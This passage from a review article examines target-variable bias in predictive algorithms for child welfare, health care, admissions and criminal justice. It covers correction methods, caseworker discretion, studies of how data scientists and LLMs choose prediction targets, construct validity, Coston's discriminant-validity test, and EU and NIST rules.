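| Accounts for the decision but not for measurement error | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Full method, estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Full method, known error rates | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
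| Trained on true outcomes without an intervention | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

When the records missed 40% of cases, accounting for the decision alone gave worse results than making no correction. The same approach worked very well when both error rates were 20%, because equal error rates do not move a cut-off at one half. The accuracy of models that corrected only one problem had stopped improving by the time the data included about 50,000 people.

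With known error rates, the full method came within about 2 to 5 points of a model trained on the true outcomes. Estimating the rates instead lowered its performance by 4 to 10 points, even though the simulation satisfied both anchors exactly.

The researchers then used data from two real programmes. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid (the paper says Medicare), the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data cover 12,994 people, and the outcome was a new diagnosis of a chronic condition within a year. The other programme offered job training, and the outcome was unemployment. The researchers added label errors for people outside each programme, made the training data less representative, and checked how well each model recovered the programme's average effect.

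When the error rates were known, the method did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. The model that accounted only for the decision was very sensitive to label errors. Models that ignored the decision predicted almost no effect. That prediction looked accurate in Oregon, where winning the lottery raised diagnoses by only 1.5 percentage points, but not for job training, which lowered unemployment by 7.7 points.

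The results with estimated error rates depended on the anchors. The minimum and base rate anchors worked well together, but any pair that included the maximum anchor did badly. The highest predicted risk in Oregon was about 85%, so no one was close to certain to receive a diagnosis.

These tests are good evidence that a developer should correct both problems together, but weaker evidence that the method would work in child welfare. The researchers themselves chose the label errors and made them constant across people, and they could use the trial data to check only average effects, not predictions for individuals. A county would also have trouble finding a base rate, since nobody knows how many children come to serious harm.

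### Whether caseworkers make up for a poor target

Supporters of tools like the AFST point out that a person makes the final decision. Screeners hear details that the model lacks. Guerdan and colleagues note that social workers consider immediate threats to a child's safety, while the score predicts a long-term outcome.

Some evidence suggests that human judgement helps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with hundreds of social workers in which human oversight of an algorithm made decisions both more efficient and more equitable. In Allegheny County, supervisors overrode the tool in about a quarter of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation. During the tool's first year, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they were shown. This suggests that screeners could recognise a miscalculated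 score. It doesn't show that they could correct for a poor target, because the correct scores were predictions of the same target.

Screeners would have difficulty correcting for the tool's proxy target because they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to see how it worked. Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners made decisions closer to the scores than colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. Any correction that depends on experience may therefore weaken as those colleagues leave.

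Caseworkers can also limit the effect of a bad score by ignoring it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a score that predicts removal. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that it relied too much on a family's history and missed the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Discounting scores limits both the harm from a poor target and the benefit from a good one.

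Caseworkers cannot detect a systematic error by looking at one family at a time. If removals overstate the danger to children in families that officials have watched closely for years, each of those families will have a long file that seems to justify its high score. Detecting the error requires comparing many families on an outcome other than removal, such as injuries treated in hospitals.

Laboratory research offers little guidance on when caseworkers should distrust a score. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use predictions. In 66 of them, researchers treated the label as the true outcome, gave participants no information that the model lacked, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. Researchers can't use such experiments to distinguish justified doubts about a model's target from a general dislike of algorithms.

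Allegheny County plans to give screeners feedback on which of their overrides improve or weaken performance. This feedback could help if the county measures performance by children's safety. If the county used removals instead, a screener who investigated a low-scoring family and arranged help that kept the child safe at home would appear to have made a mistake, because no removal followed.

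## Choosing a prediction target and testing whether the model predicts it

The developers of the Allegheny tool could use hospital records to check their two targets, and they dropped one. Most developers have less data for checking a target, and what they predict often depends on which variables happen to be in their data.

### How data scientists settle on a target

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care. Each described choosing a target for a past project, then worked through an invented case, such as identifying students at academic risk. They mostly started with data that someone had collected for another purpose, and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. (*Bricolage* is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand.)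 In textbook measurement, by contrast, researchers define a construct, design a way to measure it and then collect the data.

The data scientists balanced validity against four other criteria: how accurately a model could predict the target, how simple the target was to explain and maintain, whether it would work at other institutions, and what it would cost. They were often strict about accuracy but flexible about validity. One data scientist continued a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. Validity is easier to compromise on because no single number like this measures it.

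Some data scientists switched targets when the first proved hard to predict. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. When that proved too difficult, the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the data. But those measurements were also close to the definition of kidney function, so the model may have been predicting little more than its own inputs. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

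Others combined several outcomes because no single one covered the construct. To measure students' "academic work ethic", one data scientist predicted their school grades from standardised test scores and treated the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. Students who scored badly on this measure later seemed more willing to copy homework. That is some evidence for the measure, but a student's grades could also fall below the prediction because of illness or a part-time job. Another data scientist built a latent-variable model of student engagement, but went back to a single outcome that was easier to defend after colleagues distrusted the model when its results suggested that their new product features hadn't worked.

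Some targets came from earlier projects. For example, one participant suggested predicting whether applicants' university grades would average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. Another participant used pupils' performance on an early online lesson as a measure of reading ability, after checking it against test scores from the few schools that had them. Only one participant reported giving up on a project. It was meant to find undiagnosed coeliac disease among all of a clinic's patients, but the test results came only from patients whose doctors already thought they looked ill.

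The sample was small and came from the researchers' professional contacts, so it can't show how common these practices are. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, because several participants had relaxed their standards for validity as they revised their targets.

### When a language model writes the analysis

Analysts now delegate some of these choices to AI. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

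Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code to predict three outcomes: whether someone would report a child to the authorities again, how much a patient's care would cost, and how much a jobseeker would earn. Some people in each dataset had received an intervention, such as an investigation or job training, but the decision required predicting what would happen without one. Code counted as correct if it estimated the outcome without an intervention, for example by training only on data from people who had received none.

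The researchers varied how much explanation the prompt included and collected 9,240 responses. A language model graded them, and its grades for the code almost always matched an author's in the samples the researchers checked. The table shows the share of responses with correct code for three of the seven types of prompt. The newer models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

| What the prompt contained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
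|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the data | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The task and the data | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Also how the intervention affects outcomes | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Also how the intervention affects outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

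The newer models needed only a plain description of the situation, but without it they usually failed two of the three tasks. They may have done better on the employment task because its data are well known in research on cause and effect.

With the basic prompt, the newer models wrote in 57% of their child welfare responses that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code in those responses did not account for this. Most of these responses included a warning that the code did not estimate the outcome without an intervention, so an analyst who read the explanation would have learned of the problem.

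Even correct code relies on the assumption that nothing missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. When the prompt specified which people to train on but did not mention assumptions, only 21% of the newer models' responses with correct code named any assumption.

The study covers only one of the five sources of target variable bias, the effect of past interventions. The prompts specified which recorded variable to predict, so a response could count as correct even if it used a poor proxy, such as the cost of care for health need. A success rate of 100% therefore shows that the models learned from the right people, but not that they would have chosen a good proxy. Zhang and Coston leave that question to future research.

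### Checking a measure of success at university

Suppose a university wants to admit applicants who will succeed there, and trains a model to predict their average first-year grade. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts social scientists' methods for judging whether a measure like this reflects its construct, which here is success at university. The paper divides construct validity into seven aspects, including face validity (the measurements look plausible) and hypothesis validity (they support interesting theories about the construct). The other five require closer checks.

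*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing irrelevant. The university must first decide what it means by success, since the students who learn the most may not be the ones who graduate fastest or earn the highest salaries. First-year grades leave out everything that happens later, which personnel psychologists call deficiency, and partly reflect how hard students' courses are, which they call contamination. How a measure combines its parts also matters, because an average can give the same score to a student with steady marks and one who excels in half the courses and fails the rest.

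*Convergent validity* is agreement with other validated measures of the same construct. The university could compare first-year grades with results on final examinations marked by outsiders. Agreement with second-year grades would be weaker evidence, because the same departments award both. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar warning about COMPAS, which would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests.

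A measure has *discriminant validity* only if it is no more closely related to a different construct than the construct it is meant to measure is. First-year grades will be somewhat related to the quality of students' schools, because good schools teach useful things. But grades may also reward students who have already covered the first-year material, which is different from being able to learn it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss the same problem with admission tests in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. A student from a poorly funded school may get a low score for lack of preparation, and a university that interprets the score as limited ability to learn may deny that student the chance to catch up.

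A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts other things it should be related to, beyond those used to construct it. First-year grades should predict graduation, for example. If students from poor families graduated less often than other students with the same grades, the university would need to find out whether the grades were misleading or the students had run out of money. Testing a model on held-out data is a different check, because it shows only how well the model predicts grades. Black patients were found to be sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs, which Jacobs and Wallach describe as a failure of predictive validity.

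*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. Selecting applicants on predicted first-year grades might lead schools to teach first-year material early instead of teaching their own courses well. Jacobs and Wallach describe how US school districts judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, which encouraged some teachers to teach to the test.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree. For discriminant validity in particular, it is hard to say how strong a correlation with something like race has to be before it counts as a problem.

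### Coston's test of discriminant validity

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, compares how well a score predicts different outcomes instead of setting a fixed limit. The developer chooses one or more *permissible proxies*, outcomes that are reasonable stand-ins for the true one, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the model should not be predicting. The impermissible proxy might be race or, for a depression test, chronic pain. The model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. The Allegheny evaluation used cancer as a placebo outcome in a similar way.

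Coston's main example uses data on US law students. A logistic regression predicted whether their first-year grades would be above the median, based on their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible ones were gender and race, which Coston tested separately. For race, the test works as follows:

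1. Using data set aside for this purpose, convert the model's score into a separate calibrated probability for each of the four outcomes: the three permissible proxies and race. Without this step, a score designed to predict grades could look bad at predicting race simply because it was on the wrong scale.
2. On new data, calculate the loss for each outcome and each student. Coston uses *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 90% for the right answer gives a loss of 0.11, and 50% gives 0.69.
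3. Rank each student's four losses, with 1 for the outcome predicted best and 4 for the one predicted worst.
4. Average the rank of race across all students. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts race at least as well as the permissible proxies. In the borderline case, the four losses are interchangeable and race has an average rank of 2.5.
5. Randomly shuffle each student's losses among the four outcomes many times. If the shuffled average is rarely as high as the real one, reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the model has discriminant validity with respect to race. "Rarely" normally means less than 5% of the time, but the cut-off is stricter when a developer runs several tests.

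The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, which also failed.

The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a score that contained no information would fail the test. Coston argues that calibrating each outcome separately removes the effect of how common the outcomes are, but calibration removes only part of that effect. The data classify 93% of students as White, so after calibration an uninformative score would give every student a 93% probability of being White. The loss would be 0.07 for the White students, compared with about 0.69 for guessing whether someone's grades are above the median. Race would therefore rank ahead of both kinds of grades for 93% of students.

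AUC is better evidence here because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. The original model predicted race with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for overall grades and 0.76 for the bar exam, which is good reason to worry about that model. The case against the model trained to hide race is less clear. Its correlation with race was only 0.10, down from 0.39, yet it failed the test just as decisively, as we would expect if the high proportion of White students caused the result.

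### What a pass or a failure means

Coston then applied the test to COMPAS scores. The permissible proxy was rearrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. With only one permissible proxy, the test compares the two losses directly instead of ranking them. COMPAS did not pass for either impermissible proxy. The result for age was clear, but people under 25 are a minority of the defendants, so the problem with common and rare outcomes probably affects it too. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, and passing required a value below 0.025 because Coston ran two tests. If race had been the only test, COMPAS would have passed at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

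Passing the test would have shown only that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts race. COMPAS could still predict crime poorly. Coston acknowledges this and recommends using the test alongside checks on other kinds of validity. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail and so had no opportunity to reoffend.

A pass also rules out only the impermissible proxies that the developer thought to test. A law school model that mainly predicted parents' income might pass the test for both race and gender. When there are several permissible proxies, a model can pass even if it predicts race better than one of them. For example, if race ranked third for every student, its average rank would be 3, which is above 2.5.

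Failing is also inconclusive, because the test starts from the assumption that the model lacks discriminant validity, and a small sample may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption even if the model is sound. The procedure limits only the chance of passing a bad model. Coston advises developers whose model fails to collect more data if the sample was small, then to reconsider the target before they try other models. If they keep changing the model until one passes, it may have passed by luck.

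### Whether a poor target is a reason not to predict

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a mismatch between the target and the construct is one reason to distrust predictive optimization as a category. They define the term as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in a review of 387 articles and reports and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Optum's Impact Pro.

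Another of the eight is Navigate, which universities use to find students at risk of dropping out. According to a table on Wang and colleagues' project page, its target varies between universities. Some predict whether a student will enrol again the next autumn, and others whether the student will graduate within four years. The table also lists a third target, graduation at any time. A student who takes a year off would count as a dropout under the first definition but might not under the third.

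Developers usually defend such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that target mismatch undermines the claim that they are accurate and, if the mismatch is related to race, the claim that they are fair. Social scientists also use proxies, but mostly to study groups, whereas these systems rely on them for decisions about individuals. Target mismatch is one of seven flaws that Wang and colleagues describe. Others include the limited predictability of people's lives and people's tendency to game a known measure.

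Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify each predictive optimization system before anyone uses it, rather than leaving critics to prove that it does harm. Their 2023 draft calls these systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the published 2024 version is milder, saying that the concerns they raise cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms.

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is strong, since they choose the target and usually have the data to check it. Wang and colleagues' further claim that technical changes cannot get around any of the seven flaws is too pessimistic about targets. In care management, training on chronic conditions instead of cost greatly reduced the mismatch. The claim is more convincing for criminal risk scores, because no good record of offending exists.

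The main reply is that people also rely on poor proxies. An admissions officer may treat a polished essay as a sign of ability when it reflects expensive coaching. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Mukundan and colleagues add that interviews or work samples used in place of an AI score also need validation.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this defence of algorithms the "Awful Human Argument". They respond that machines often create new problems and distract from what makes the decision difficult. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives to both algorithms and human discretion, namely simple rules based on categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A university that used a lottery would still need a valid minimum standard, but it would not have to rank the qualified applicants by a doubtful measure of success.

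A fair comparison between people and models would use an outcome closer to the purpose of the decision than the model's target, as the Larimer County trial did with children's injuries. The number of other chances a person has also matters, since an applicant rejected by one employer can apply to others with different criteria, but a defendant can't choose another court.

### What the rules require

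The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and university admissions. Mukundan and colleagues explain that Article 10 covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure and represent. A developer who uses first-year grades to represent success would be making such an assumption. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main deadline for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the duties on data unchanged.

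The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk management framework. In its guidance, NIST asks developers to demonstrate that a system is valid before they deploy it, and discusses the use of proxies for qualities such as honesty and "hireability".

Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require a "validity case" for any system that makes consequential claims about people. The institution using the system would have to state exactly what it claims the output means and provide evidence for that claim. If the evidence proved inadequate, the institution might have to limit how it used the system or reconsider past decisions. For example, a university could say that its model predicts first-year grades, but it would need further evidence to say that a low score shows a lack of academic potential.
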